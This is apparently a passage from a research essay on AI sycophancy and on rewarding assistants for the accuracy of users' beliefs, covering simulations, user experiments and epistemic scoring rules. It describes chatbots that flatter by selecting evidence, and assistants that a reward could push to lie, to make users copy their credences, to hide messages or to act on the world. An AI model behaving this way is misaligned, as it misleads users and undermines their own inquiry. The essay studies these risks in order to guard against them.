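The first term represents the pull of flattery. Its strength, *a*, is how strongly the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes being echoed. The second term pulls the user back towards 50-50, more strongly when *r* is higher. If *a* is less than 2*r*, the user always returns to being undecided. Above that value, being undecided is unstable. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, the user settles at a credence of about 0.9 in one of the two views, and small early differences determine which one.

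In this model, strong outside evidence can move the user out of the false state. But if a truthful assistant picks evidence that suits the user, that evidence strengthens the feedback, so checking that each fact is true does not help. The equation is best taken as an illustration, because Ghosh and colleagues did not fit it to data from real people, and it assumes that users drift back towards 50-50 without new evidence, which a Bayesian would not do.

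### Warning the user

Another remedy is to tell users that chatbots may flatter them. Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters. This user estimates the rate of flattery and the answer to the question together. Spirals became much rarer, but when the actual rate of flattery was between 10% and 50%, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. At higher rates, the user noticed the flattery and stopped relying on the replies.

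Even with both remedies, an informed user and a truthful bot, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot once the rate of flattery reached 20%. The truthful bot was more misleading than the one that could invent data. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected facts are harder to recognise as flattery than invented ones.

The remaining risk is small because an informed user has a correct model of the bot, so when they first become 99% sure of something, they are wrong at most 1% of the time. Because the user starts at 50-50, this limits spirals to about one conversation in 99, averaged over the rates of flattery that the user considered possible. Perfect updating therefore protects people fairly well if they also know how the bot selects its replies. Real users know much less, and a warning may not be enough. Chandra and colleagues cite two users with serious delusions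 who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

The informed user is in a position like the one described by *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In their example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50%. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible can choose how to investigate, but the judge knows the method and the prosecutor has to report the result honestly.

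The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. It implicates 30% + 70% × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Half of these are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge convicts 60% of defendants although only 30% are guilty, despite updating correctly every time. The judge's average credence in guilt is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as Dorst's limit requires. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, the same as if they had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

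The prosecutor aims for a particular verdict, while the sycophantic bot only agrees with whatever the user has just said. In both cases, another party's choice of evidence makes a serious error more common, even though the person updating on that evidence knows how it was chosen.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths analyse a chatbot that makes up examples to fit the user's hypothesis. Suppose the user draws a hypothesis from their current beliefs and the chatbot responds with an example that this hypothesis would produce. Averaged over the hypotheses the user might state, each example *d* then appears with exactly the probability the user already gave it, P(*d*). The average posterior for any hypothesis *h* is therefore:

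sum over *d* of P(*d*) × [P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*d*)] = P(*h*)

The two P(*d*) terms cancel, and the probabilities of all possible examples given *h* add up to 1, so users learn nothing on average. But each user sees a run of examples that fit their own guess and becomes surer of it. If everyone starts with a credence of 0.2 in the true hypothesis and eventually becomes certain of something, a fifth of them will be certain of the truth and the rest of something false. With examples from the real world instead, users would tend to converge on the truth.

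Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which in this study was "all three numbers are even". A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them new examples over three rounds, and each time they stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the confirming version of the chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12, and the disconfirming version 2, 8, 14.

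| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The unmodified chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Random examples led to five times as many discoveries and made people much less confident, which was appropriate because most people were still wrong. The result is less clear for the instructed versions, since the difference in discoveries between confirming and contradicting guesses was not statistically significant. The task was also abstract and low-stakes, and people were not deeply attached to their guesses.

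### Advice that brought people closer together

A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions after chatting with an AI model for about three minutes and others without any AI.

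The AI was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the chats brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without AI, their choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the chats reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected such advice to widen it. People also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

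Flattery still made a difference. A more sycophantic version, told to make users feel confident in their leaning, raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and had no significant effect on the gap. Users found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard version. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several from the second half of 2026. All favoured the user's leaning, but less strongly than the sycophantic version did.

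Their explanation is that people expect flattery and allow for it. Suppose an adviser agrees with 90% of users who are right and 60% of users who are wrong. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so a user who is 70% sure should become 78% sure. Disagreement is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1/4, and should lower the same user's confidence to 37%. If that user thought the adviser agreed with only 10% of users who are wrong, agreement would raise their confidence to 95%. The gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly, which supports this explanation. However, those people may differ in other ways, and the analysis of why the gap narrowed was exploratory.

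### How the results fit together

The experiments used different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared sycophantic advice with no advice. Batista and Griffiths compared different ways of choosing examples, and Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with critical ones, so neither of these two experiments had a group without AI. Sycophantic advice can be better than no advice but still much worse than impartial advice.

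The advice also differed in how much information it contained. A model with accurate information about tax brackets can correct a user's arithmetic while praising their instincts, and 38% of the considerations it raised went against the user. In the rule puzzle, the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence, so choosing them to fit the guess removed most of their value as evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence in conversations where the AI stated more facts, which fits this explanation.

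The length of the conversation probably also matters. The simulated users had 100 rounds to spiral, and real cases have developed over weeks, whereas the chats about decisions lasted three minutes. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because three rounds were enough to mislead people in the rule puzzle. The choice of topics may matter too, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could do more harm when a belief is part of someone's identity.

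Finally, an average is a poor measure of rare disasters. The experiment included about 5,000 conversations with the standard AI. If one in a thousand had ended in a delusion, the roughly five cases would have been too few to noticeably change the average. Chandra and colleagues report that one project has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling, and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. Both findings can therefore be true, with current AI advice improving many ordinary decisions but leading a small proportion of people into serious error.

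### Recording how the evidence was chosen

A model of only the user's credences and updating rule would not capture this problem, and a sycophantic assistant could even use the model to choose more flattering evidence.

The record must also include how each piece of evidence was chosen. Suppose the user initially thinks the supplement has a 50% chance of working, and an assistant tells them 12 facts in its favour, each from a separate set of findings. As in the simulations, each finding has a 60% chance of being favourable if the supplement works and a 40% chance if it does not.

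| How the assistant chose each fact | Chance of a favourable fact if it works | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Correct credence after 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 99% |
| The most favourable of two | 0.84 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 96% |
| The most favourable of ten | 0.9999 | 0.994 | 1.006 | 52% |

The facts could be identical in all three rows. A user who assumed the assistant had chosen them at random would reach 99% in each. An assistant that recorded only the facts could not tell that this was a mistake in the last row.

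Users also select evidence themselves. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people search for phrases such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and do not notice that this biases the results. An assistant that answers only the narrow question gives them similarly biased evidence, so the record should include what the user asked as well as what they read.

Developers cannot control what friends or websites tell the user, but they can control the assistant. The assistant could select its evidence before looking at the user's opinion, or state how many of the relevant findings support each side. Developers could check how it selects evidence with the same kind of test as for its conclusions. Conlon and Schwardmann compared replies to pairs of opening messages that stated opposite leanings, and found that their standard AI was 23 percentage points more likely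 to raise a consideration when it favoured the user's leaning. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that users try something similar by starting several new conversations with slightly different leanings.

This constraint complicates the earlier idea of fitting an explanation to the user's own reasons, because that is also a form of selection. If Ana relies on her two friends, the assistant has good reason to discuss their shared article first. It can use her record to choose where to start, but it should not use the record to select evidence that favours one side. If the friends turn out to have separate sources, the assistant should tell her that too, even though it makes her belief in the supplement more reasonable.

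## Measuring accuracy: epistemic utility and its limits

To reward an assistant for making its user's beliefs more accurate, developers need a way to grade a credence against the facts. Philosophers have studied such grades for decades, mainly to explain what makes a person's own credences reasonable. They did not set out to address the incentives of an assistant rewarded for the accuracy of someone else's credences.

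### Scoring a credence

A scoring rule gives each credence a penalty that depends on whether the claim is true. For a credence of *x*, the two most common rules are:

| Score | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − *x*)² | *x*² |
| Logarithmic | −ln *x* | −ln(1 − *x*) |

Lower scores are better, although some philosophers reverse the sign, which changes nothing important. If the supplement does not work, a user with a credence of 0.69 gets a Brier penalty of 0.69², or about 0.48, and a user with a credence of 0.43 gets about 0.18. The logarithmic penalties are 1.17 and 0.56. Learning that the two friends read the same article removes more than half of the penalty on either score, although the user is still far from the truth.

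The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they penalise extreme confidence. Raising confidence in a false claim from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.02 to the Brier penalty but 2.3 to the logarithmic penalty, which becomes infinite at certainty. A developer who worries mainly about delusions might prefer the logarithmic score, but a single overconfident belief could then outweigh all the user's other beliefs.

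Both rules are *strictly proper*, which means that a person expects the lowest penalty only if they report their actual credence. For the Brier score, suppose the person's credence is *p* and they report *x*. By their own lights, the expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *x*² − 2*px* + *p* = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on *x*, and (*x* − *p*)² is zero only when *x* = *p*, so any other report has a higher expected penalty.

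Some natural-looking scores fail this test. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a credence of *x* in a true claim should be worth *x*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* points out that this rule is improper. The rule in effect penalises a credence by its distance from the truth. Someone with a credence of 0.69 would expect a penalty of 0.43 for reporting it and only 0.31 for claiming to be certain, so the rule encourages exaggeration.

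### Why accuracy supports Bayes' rule

Epistemic utility theory treats credences as options, uses a score as their utility, and applies rules from decision theory. Joyce (1998) used this approach in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. His decision rule is that nobody should choose an option if another would do better however things turn out.

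Suppose a user gives "the supplement works" a credence of 0.69 and, when asked separately, gives "the supplement does not work" 0.43. These add up to 1.12 instead of 1. Lowering each by 0.06 improves the total Brier penalty in either case:

| Credences | Total penalty if it works | Total penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 and 0.43 | 0.281 | 0.801 |
| 0.63 and 0.37 | 0.274 | 0.794 |

Joyce proved that, for certain measures of accuracy, if credences break the laws of probability, some other set of credences is more accurate however the world turns out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more general theorem that covers every continuous, strictly proper score. The theorem also shows that credences that obey those laws never have such a rival.

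Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, applied similar reasoning to updating. They asked which plan for responding to evidence has the best expected accuracy, judged by the person's prior. Recall the user who starts at 0.2 and may hear a favourable report from a friend, with a 60% chance if the supplement works and a 20% chance if it does not. The table compares three plans:

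| Plan | Credence after a report | Credence after no report | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Bayes' rule | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.140 |
| Ignore the friend | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| Ignore the prior | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.204 |

Bayes' rule has the lowest expected penalty because the scoring rule is strictly proper. The user's prior implies that the supplement works in 43% of the cases where the friend makes a report, so a credence of 0.43 minimizes the expected penalty in those cases. The same reasoning gives 0.11 when there is no report. The user in the last row, who neglects the base rate, should expect a lower penalty from ignoring the friend.

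Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb developed this programme further by deriving the main principles of Bayesianism from the single norm that people should minimise the inaccuracy of their credences. Pettigrew and Ray Briggs proved that anyone who plans to depart from Bayes' rule could have chosen a different prior and plan that together would score better in every possible case.

Pettigrew's work also shows that accuracy does little to determine which credences a person should start with. Someone who cares only about the worst case should start with a credence of 0.5, where the Brier penalty cannot exceed 0.25. People who tolerate more risk may start elsewhere. An assistant can therefore use the theory to show a user that their credences are incoherent, but not that 0.2 was the wrong prior.

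### Objections to the theory

Joyce's original proof relied on six axioms about how to measure distance from the truth. Maher argues in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of these are implausible and that the proof fails without them. The later theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the score is continuous and strictly proper, but that assumption needs a defence too. Joyce defends it by arguing that for any credences that obey the laws of probability, some body of evidence makes them the only rational ones to hold. A score should therefore not imply that a person with those credences could expect other credences to be just as accurate. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument, and Pettigrew has defended it.

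Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a different problem, that improving accuracy can conflict with following the evidence. Suppose someone knows that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has a credence of 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. Any pair of credences guaranteed to get a better Brier score changes the credence in heads, the one number their evidence clearly supports. The obvious correction, 0.7 and 0.3, is not guaranteed to do better, because it scores worse if the coin lands tails. An assistant that finds inconsistent credences should therefore ask what each one is based on before changing any.

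Greaves and Wallace also assume that people know in advance which pieces of evidence they might receive. Schoenfield (2017) dropped assumptions of this kind and found, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people maximise expected accuracy by updating on *the fact that they received* the evidence, which may be more informative than the evidence itself. This gives users an accuracy-based reason to consider how an assistant chose its evidence.

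These objections limit the theory's scope, but it is still a good account of why a person who cares about truth should want coherent credences and should use Bayes' rule to update them on evidence.

### An AI that scores its user

Now suppose the user holds the credence and an AI judges it. The AI gives the supplement a 0.1 chance of working, and it gets a higher reward when it expects the user's Brier penalty to be lower.

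| User's credence | Penalty the AI expects |
|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.00 | 0.10 |

The best result comes when the user has exactly the AI's credence. The earlier formula shows that this is true in general. If the AI's credence is *q* and the user's is *x*, the AI expects a penalty of:

(*x* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This expected penalty is lowest when the user's credence *x* equals the AI's credence *q*. The same holds for every strictly proper score, because under such a score, by definition, anyone who holds a credence expects it to do better than any other. An AI rewarded according to how accurate it expects the user to be therefore has an incentive to make the user copy its credences.

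The result holds even if the AI is wrong. If its credence that the supplement works were 0.9, then by its own estimate, moving the user from 0.43 to 0.9 would reduce their expected penalty from 0.31 to 0.09. If the supplement does not work, the move would increase the penalty from 0.18 to 0.81. Developers can reduce this danger by scoring users against real outcomes, which would penalise an AI whose credences are often wrong. But the AI has to choose what to say before the outcome is known, so by its own estimate it would still do best if the user adopted its credence.

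Copying is sometimes right, and most people rightly copy the weather forecast. If the AI gives many claims a credence of *q* and the user gives them *x*, copying reduces the average penalty when *q* is closer than *x* to the share of those claims that are true. The AI therefore needs a track record on similar questions and needs to have heard the user's evidence. If the AI's credence is 0.1 and Ana has independent evidence that the AI lacks, with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined credence should be 0.25, and copying 0.1 would ignore that evidence.

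Ana also needs her own reasons to trust the AI. Benjamin Levinstein describes deferring to objective chances as expecting them to be more accurate than you are under any proper scoring rule. A user who has good evidence for expecting this of an AI has no reason to object to copying it. But the reward is just as high whether Ana has such evidence or copies the AI because it sounds confident.

The reward can encourage lying. Suppose Ana's credence is 0.69 and she moves halfway towards the number the AI states. If the AI truthfully states its own credence of 0.1, she ends at about 0.40, and the AI expects a penalty of 0.18. If it falsely claims to be certain that the supplement does not work, stating 0, she ends at about 0.35, and the AI expects a penalty of only 0.15. A strictly proper score makes honesty the best policy only when it scores the speaker's own number, and here it scores Ana's.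 Honesty therefore has to be a separate requirement, as Kazeev and Phan argue. They would let an assistant choose its framing, emphasis and order of explanation, but not make anything up.

### Which claims count

A user has too many beliefs to score them all equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions beliefs about the number of blades of grass on a lawn, which matter less to most people than beliefs about the fundamental constants of the universe. Goldman proposes counting only beliefs about questions that interest the person. This is a sensible default for an assistant, but it misses risks that the user does not know to ask about, such as the danger of ibuprofen for the pregnant woman with a headache in the earlier example.

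The number of beliefs also matters. If the reward depends on the user's total penalty, the assistant can increase its reward by discouraging the user from forming opinions on new questions. If it depends on the average, the assistant can add trivial truths. If a user's only scored belief has a penalty of 0.18, becoming certain that 2 + 2 = 4 would lower the average to 0.09. Jennifer Carr pointed out the underlying problem, which resembles the one philosophers face when comparing populations of different sizes. Developers can avoid it by fixing the list of questions before the conversation starts.

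Weights need similar care. It may seem natural to penalise a mistake more if it does more harm. Suppose a user finds a lump that has a 0.1 chance of being cancer, and the developer makes errors count nine times as much if it is cancer. The expected penalty is then:

0.1 × 9(1 − *x*)² + 0.9 × *x*²

This is lowest at *x* = 0.5, so the reward would favour convincing the user that they have a 0.5 chance of having cancer. Levinstein showed that a score is not strictly proper if its weights depend in this way on what turns out to be true. Giving the whole question one weight, whichever answer is true, avoids this distortion. The harm should be considered when the user decides what to do, since a 0.1 chance of cancer is already an excellent reason to see a doctor.

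Standard scores also give no credit for being nearly right. In Graham Oddie's example, one person is certain that the flag of Suriname has two stars, and another is evenly split between two and three. The flag has one. The first person receives the larger Brier penalty, 2 compared with 1.5, although two is closer to the truth than three. For quantities such as doses or dates, developers would need a score that accounts for distance from the true value.

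### One false belief for ten true ones

Adding up penalties allows an assistant to sacrifice the accuracy of one belief to improve that of others. Hilary Greaves gives an extreme example, which *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein 2017) discusses in detail. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. The probability that each will come out is 1 − 0.5*x*, where *x* is her credence that there is a child in front of her.

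If Emily believes what she sees, each of the ten children has a 50% chance of coming out. The best she can do is have a credence of 0.5 that each will come out, for a total Brier penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, she gets a penalty of 1 for that belief, but all ten children will come out and she can predict this perfectly, so her total penalty is 1. Greaves argues that a theory based on accuracy would have to recommend denying the obvious in this case, although doing so is clearly irrational.

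Konek and Levinstein reply that judging a belief differs from judging the act of adopting it. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket does not match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but the detective's notes are wrong if they do not match the basket. Beliefs, like the notes, succeed by fitting the world rather than by changing it, as actions do. If Emily wanted only accuracy, making herself deny that the child is there would be an effective *act*, but her belief would still be irrational.

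This is a good defence of the theory as an account of Emily's beliefs, but it offers no protection against an assistant, because everything an assistant says is an act that is rewarded according to its effects. Suppose a user would accept corrections more readily if they believed that the assistant was never wrong. This false belief adds at most 1 to their penalty. If it lets the assistant reduce the penalties on ten other claims from 0.18 to 0.01 each, the total falls by at least 0.7, so the assistant earns more reward by lying.

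The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more ordinary case, in which someone with no evidence for God's existence believes in God to win a research grant that will lead to many true beliefs. It also notes that Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn think some accuracy-based theories can avoid endorsing such trade-offs. For an assistant, the simplest protection is a rule against saying anything it expects to make one of the user's beliefs less accurate, whatever the benefit to other beliefs.

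### Beliefs that affect the outcome

Many ordinary beliefs influence whether they come true. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of passing an exam if they expect to do well, because they will keep studying, and a 5% chance if they expect to fail. The accurate credence in passing is 0.6 in the first case, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and 0.05 in the second, with a penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05. An assistant that optimized only for accuracy would persuade the student that they were going to fail, because failure is easier to predict.

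The assistant can avoid this by making conditional claims instead. "You have a good chance if you keep studying and almost none if you stop" is true whatever the student expects. Developers could score those two claims and leave the unconditional prediction out of the reward.

An assistant that can act can also change the world to match a user's belief. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns that AI agents could make trades that seem to confirm a false market prediction. If a user wrongly believes that a share price will fall, the assistant might make the user more accurate by selling the shares, without teaching them anything. The reward should therefore exclude any improvement in accuracy that the assistant causes by affecting the outcome.

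### Moral and contested claims

Scoring a belief's accuracy requires knowing whether the claim is true. Whether the death penalty deters crime is a factual question, though a hard one to answer, but developers have no outcome to check for whether the death penalty is just. If they used the AI's own moral credence in place of an outcome, the copying result would apply, and the AI would earn reward for converting users to its moral views. The score should therefore exclude moral claims, but it can include the factual beliefs behind them.

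The boundary between moral and factual claims is not always clear, and Kazeev and Phan cite research showing that people confuse the two. They also note that someone has to choose what counts as a good outcome. An educational recommendation might aim for higher earnings, more autonomy or a more cohesive society. They would use the user's own goal where possible.

Even for factual claims, someone has to decide which answer is correct. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) contrasts two ways of governing how an AI judges arguments. A Platonic approach assumes a privileged standpoint from which someone can certify correct reasoning, and by default ignores who is speaking. A Liberal approach sets fair procedures for inquiry and lets the AI consider an argument's source when it has a principled reason to. Loi accepts the Platonic approach for claims that people can check directly but prefers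 the Liberal one for testimony, which makes up most of what AI systems encounter.

Loi's experiments give a reason to doubt that an AI's own judgement is neutral enough to be the standard. The model GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy at 0.36 out of 1 when the text named the anti-war group CODEPINK as its source, and at 0.64 when otherwise identical text named the College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were 0.74 and 0.72. The source may sometimes be relevant, since a group that argues against its usual position can seem more sincere. But in some of the written explanations that Loi examined, judgements about the source had affected the score for the argument itself. An AI that rewarded users for agreeing with such ratings would pass on any distortion in them.

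### Improving people's beliefs without asking

Suppose Ana has heard one friend's report and has a credence of 0.43 that the supplement works. The assistant finds the other friend's message in her inbox and knows that she will wrongly treat it as new evidence, which would raise her credence to 0.69. If the supplement does not work, hiding the message would keep her Brier penalty at 0.18 instead of letting it rise to 0.48.

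Philosophers call this *epistemic paternalism*, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. Goldman introduced the term in 1991 and argued that the practice is sometimes justified. One of his main examples was the rules of evidence in court, which keep some information from jurors because they might give it too much weight. But he judged such practices by their results, and in a later book he compared common-law courts with civil-law ones, which have fewer rules of this kind. He concluded that the civil-law system does better overall at reaching the truth.

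Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended epistemic paternalism in 2013. He argued that people are often too confident in their own judgement to accept restrictions voluntarily, so leaving the choice to them will not always work. He proposed two conditions for imposing such restrictions. The reasons for improving people's beliefs must not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones, and the evidence must make it very likely that nobody affected will end up with worse beliefs.

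Critics of epistemic paternalism doubt that better beliefs alone can justify interfering with a person's inquiry. Emma Bullock argued in 2018 that its defenders face a dilemma. If better beliefs matter because they improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism and faces the usual objections. If they matter only for their own sake, it is hard to see why they should outweigh a person's right to conduct their own inquiry.

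Bullock's argument is stronger against an assistant than against a court, because jurors decide the fate of a defendant who has a strong claim to an accurate verdict, while Ana is deciding what to believe about her own supplement. A developer would also find it difficult to meet Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions, because a rule that helps Ana may harm another user whose friends do have separate evidence, and the company may profit from what its assistant hides.

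Hiding the message is also unnecessary if an explanation would work. The assistant could show Ana the message and ask whether both friends had read the same article. She would then stay at 0.43 and might notice the same mistake next time. Paternalism has an advantage only when people would not understand or accept the explanation. Even then, the assistant could ask Ana in advance whether to filter her messages, and filtering with her consent would not be paternalistic in this sense.

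### Supplying evidence and leaving the conclusion to the user

An assistant could avoid much of this dispute by giving users evidence and letting them draw their own conclusions. The best formal support for this approach is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. He proved that people who update by Bayes' rule and choose the option with the highest expected utility never expect to make a worse decision by looking at free evidence first.

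In the supplement example, buying gains 1.5 units overall if the supplement works and loses 1.5 if it does not. A user who thinks it has a 0.2 chance of working would not buy, so the expected value of deciding now is 0. If the user could first hear from two independent friends, there is a 0.104 chance that both would give favourable reports. The user would then raise the probability to 0.69 and buy, for an expected gain of 0.58 units. Otherwise, the user would still not buy. Hearing from the friends first is therefore worth 0.104 × 0.58, or 0.06 units.

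Graham Oddie and later Wayne Myrvold proved versions of this result for accuracy, which apply even when no decision is at stake. For the Brier score, the expected improvement equals the average squared change in the user's credence. One friend's report would raise the user's credence from 0.2 to 0.43, and that friend's silence would lower it to 0.11, which gives an expected improvement of about 0.02. This matches the fall from 0.160 to 0.140 in the earlier table. An assistant can use the formula to choose which evidence to suggest, since the user will usually learn most from the evidence likely to change their credence most in either direction.

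The theorem has several exceptions:

- Evidence takes time to read, so it is rarely free.
- People who are averse to risk may have reason to refuse even free evidence. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow showed that this can happen when accuracy is the only goal.
- People who update badly may expect to lose, like the user who ignores the prior and goes from 0.160 to 0.204.
- People who do not know how someone selected the evidence may become confident in a falsehood.

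Another gap is that Good's theorem uses the user's expectations, while the assistant acts on its own. Suppose the assistant's credence that the supplement works is 0.02. Before it knows what the friend will say, it expects the user's Brier penalty to rise from 0.052 to 0.056 if the user listens, because a misleading report would raise the penalty by more than a correct silence would lower it. If it goes by the Brier score, the assistant would therefore prefer that the user not ask the friend.

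Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty instead falls from 0.25 to 0.23. It can never rise if the user follows Bayes' rule and agrees with the assistant about how strong each piece of evidence would be, because the evidence will on average favour whichever hypothesis is true, and the logarithmic score measures that kind of support. This is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic score for an assistant meant to inform people, even though it penalises overconfidence harshly.

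No score removes the assistant's incentive to hide evidence after reading it. Once the assistant knows that the friend's report is favourable, it expects the report to mislead the user, whichever score is used. The assistant should therefore choose its sources and commit to sharing what they contain before it reads them.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes measuring *asymmetric persuasion*, which compares how well an AI can persuade people of true claims with how well it can persuade them of anything. Emotional appeals might work equally well whether or not a claim is true, whereas letting people check the evidence should work better for true claims. Forethought also suggests testing whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related questions with an AI. This would help distinguish understanding from copying. Ana could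 repeat the assistant's 0.02 without learning anything, but she would need to understand the shared article to answer a similar question about a different product.

Giving users evidence is the better default when they have time to consider it and the assistant can present it fairly. But when someone needs to know immediately whether two medicines are safe together, the assistant should give its conclusion and let the user look at the reasons afterwards.

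### What people want to know, and what a society needs

Users already ask assistants for reputable sources, several perspectives or an honest statement of uncertainty. An assistant can follow these requests without letting them change its conclusions. But a user's wishes may conflict with one another. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* gives the example of someone who wants to satisfy their curiosity quickly but would also like to understand a subject in depth. It suggests that an assistant could sometimes ask a user what they think of the structure of their notes instead of offering to write the essay. The user has to want this kind of help, because someone who needs only a quick answer may find it pedantic.

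What one user wants may also conflict with what is good for everyone else. *Architecting Trust* imagines a user who wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. A detailed, non-judgmental account would satisfy the user's curiosity but might make the theory seem more respectable. As a compromise, the paper proposes a fixed minimum for all assistants, such as refusing to incite violence or create an immediate danger to public health. Beyond that, the assistant would add relevant context by default and leave the user in control. This seems reasonable for the flat Earth, where the context is that the theory is false. It is harder to apply where groups disagree about what counts as evidence, and *Architecting Trust* accepts that societies have no single set of epistemic goals. It suggests that, at a minimum, the systems that manage shared knowledge should be transparent, accountable and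 open to revision, and that no single organisation should own them.

Philip Kitcher's work on how scientists divide their labour, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, shows how a society can also suffer when each person's beliefs become more accurate. Suppose one more researcher would raise a leading research programme's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.62, or a neglected one's from 0.20 to 0.30. A researcher who wants to be on the winning side will join the leading programme, but the community would gain more if they joined the neglected one. Later models by Kevin Zollman and others suggest that scientists may do better with less than full communication, because more ideas then remain under study.

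If millions of people copied one AI, they would tend to investigate the same possibilities and share the same errors. *Architecting Trust* calls this epistemic homogenisation. A reward based on each user's accuracy would not account for the lost variety, because it would only penalise a mistaken idea, even if that idea prompted someone to run a useful experiment. An assistant could honestly tell a researcher that an unpopular theory has a 10% chance of being right and still help them test it.

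## Training an assistant on the accuracy of beliefs

To train an assistant on beliefs instead of approval, developers need a score that rises when the assistant does well. It could measure fidelity, truth-accuracy or *consistency*, which is how closely someone follows Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs.

For fidelity, the assistant gives a probability to each credence the user might hold, and the user then reports one:

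fidelity reward = ln P(the credence the user reports)

In the purchase example, the assistant was 60% sure that the user's credence was 0.69 and 40% sure that it was 0.43. If the user says 0.69, the reward is ln 0.6, or −0.51. The best possible reward is 0, which the assistant gets only if it was certain and right.

For truth-accuracy, the reward is the improvement in the user's Brier penalty, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

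truth-accuracy reward = (credence before − outcome)² − (credence after − outcome)²

If the supplement does nothing, a conversation that takes Ana from 0.69 to 0.43 earns 0.476 − 0.185, or about 0.29.

For consistency, the penalty is the gap between a new credence and the one that Bayes' rule gives:

consistency penalty = (new credence − Bayesian credence)²

Someone who raises their credence from 0.2 to 0.75 after one report with a likelihood ratio of 3 should have stopped at 0.43, so the penalty, which is the squared difference, is about 0.10. Developers can apply this penalty to the user's credences or to the assistant's own.

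| Objective | Data it needs | What researchers have trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Credences that users report before they see the assistant's guess | Models that infer preferences, or that notice when two people misunderstand each other |
| Truth-accuracy | The user's credences before and after a conversation, and the outcomes | Models that state how likely their own answers are to be right, and models meant to deceive listeners less |
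| Consistency | A prior, a posterior and the strength of the evidence, but no outcome | Models that update their own stated probabilities |

None of these projects trained an assistant on the measured credences of real users, so the evidence for the whole proposal is indirect.

### Imitating a Bayesian assistant

The closest work on fidelity is *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to copy a program that updates by Bayes' rule. It uses a flight-booking task with 624 simulated users, each with different preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose, but it never sees the user's preferences.

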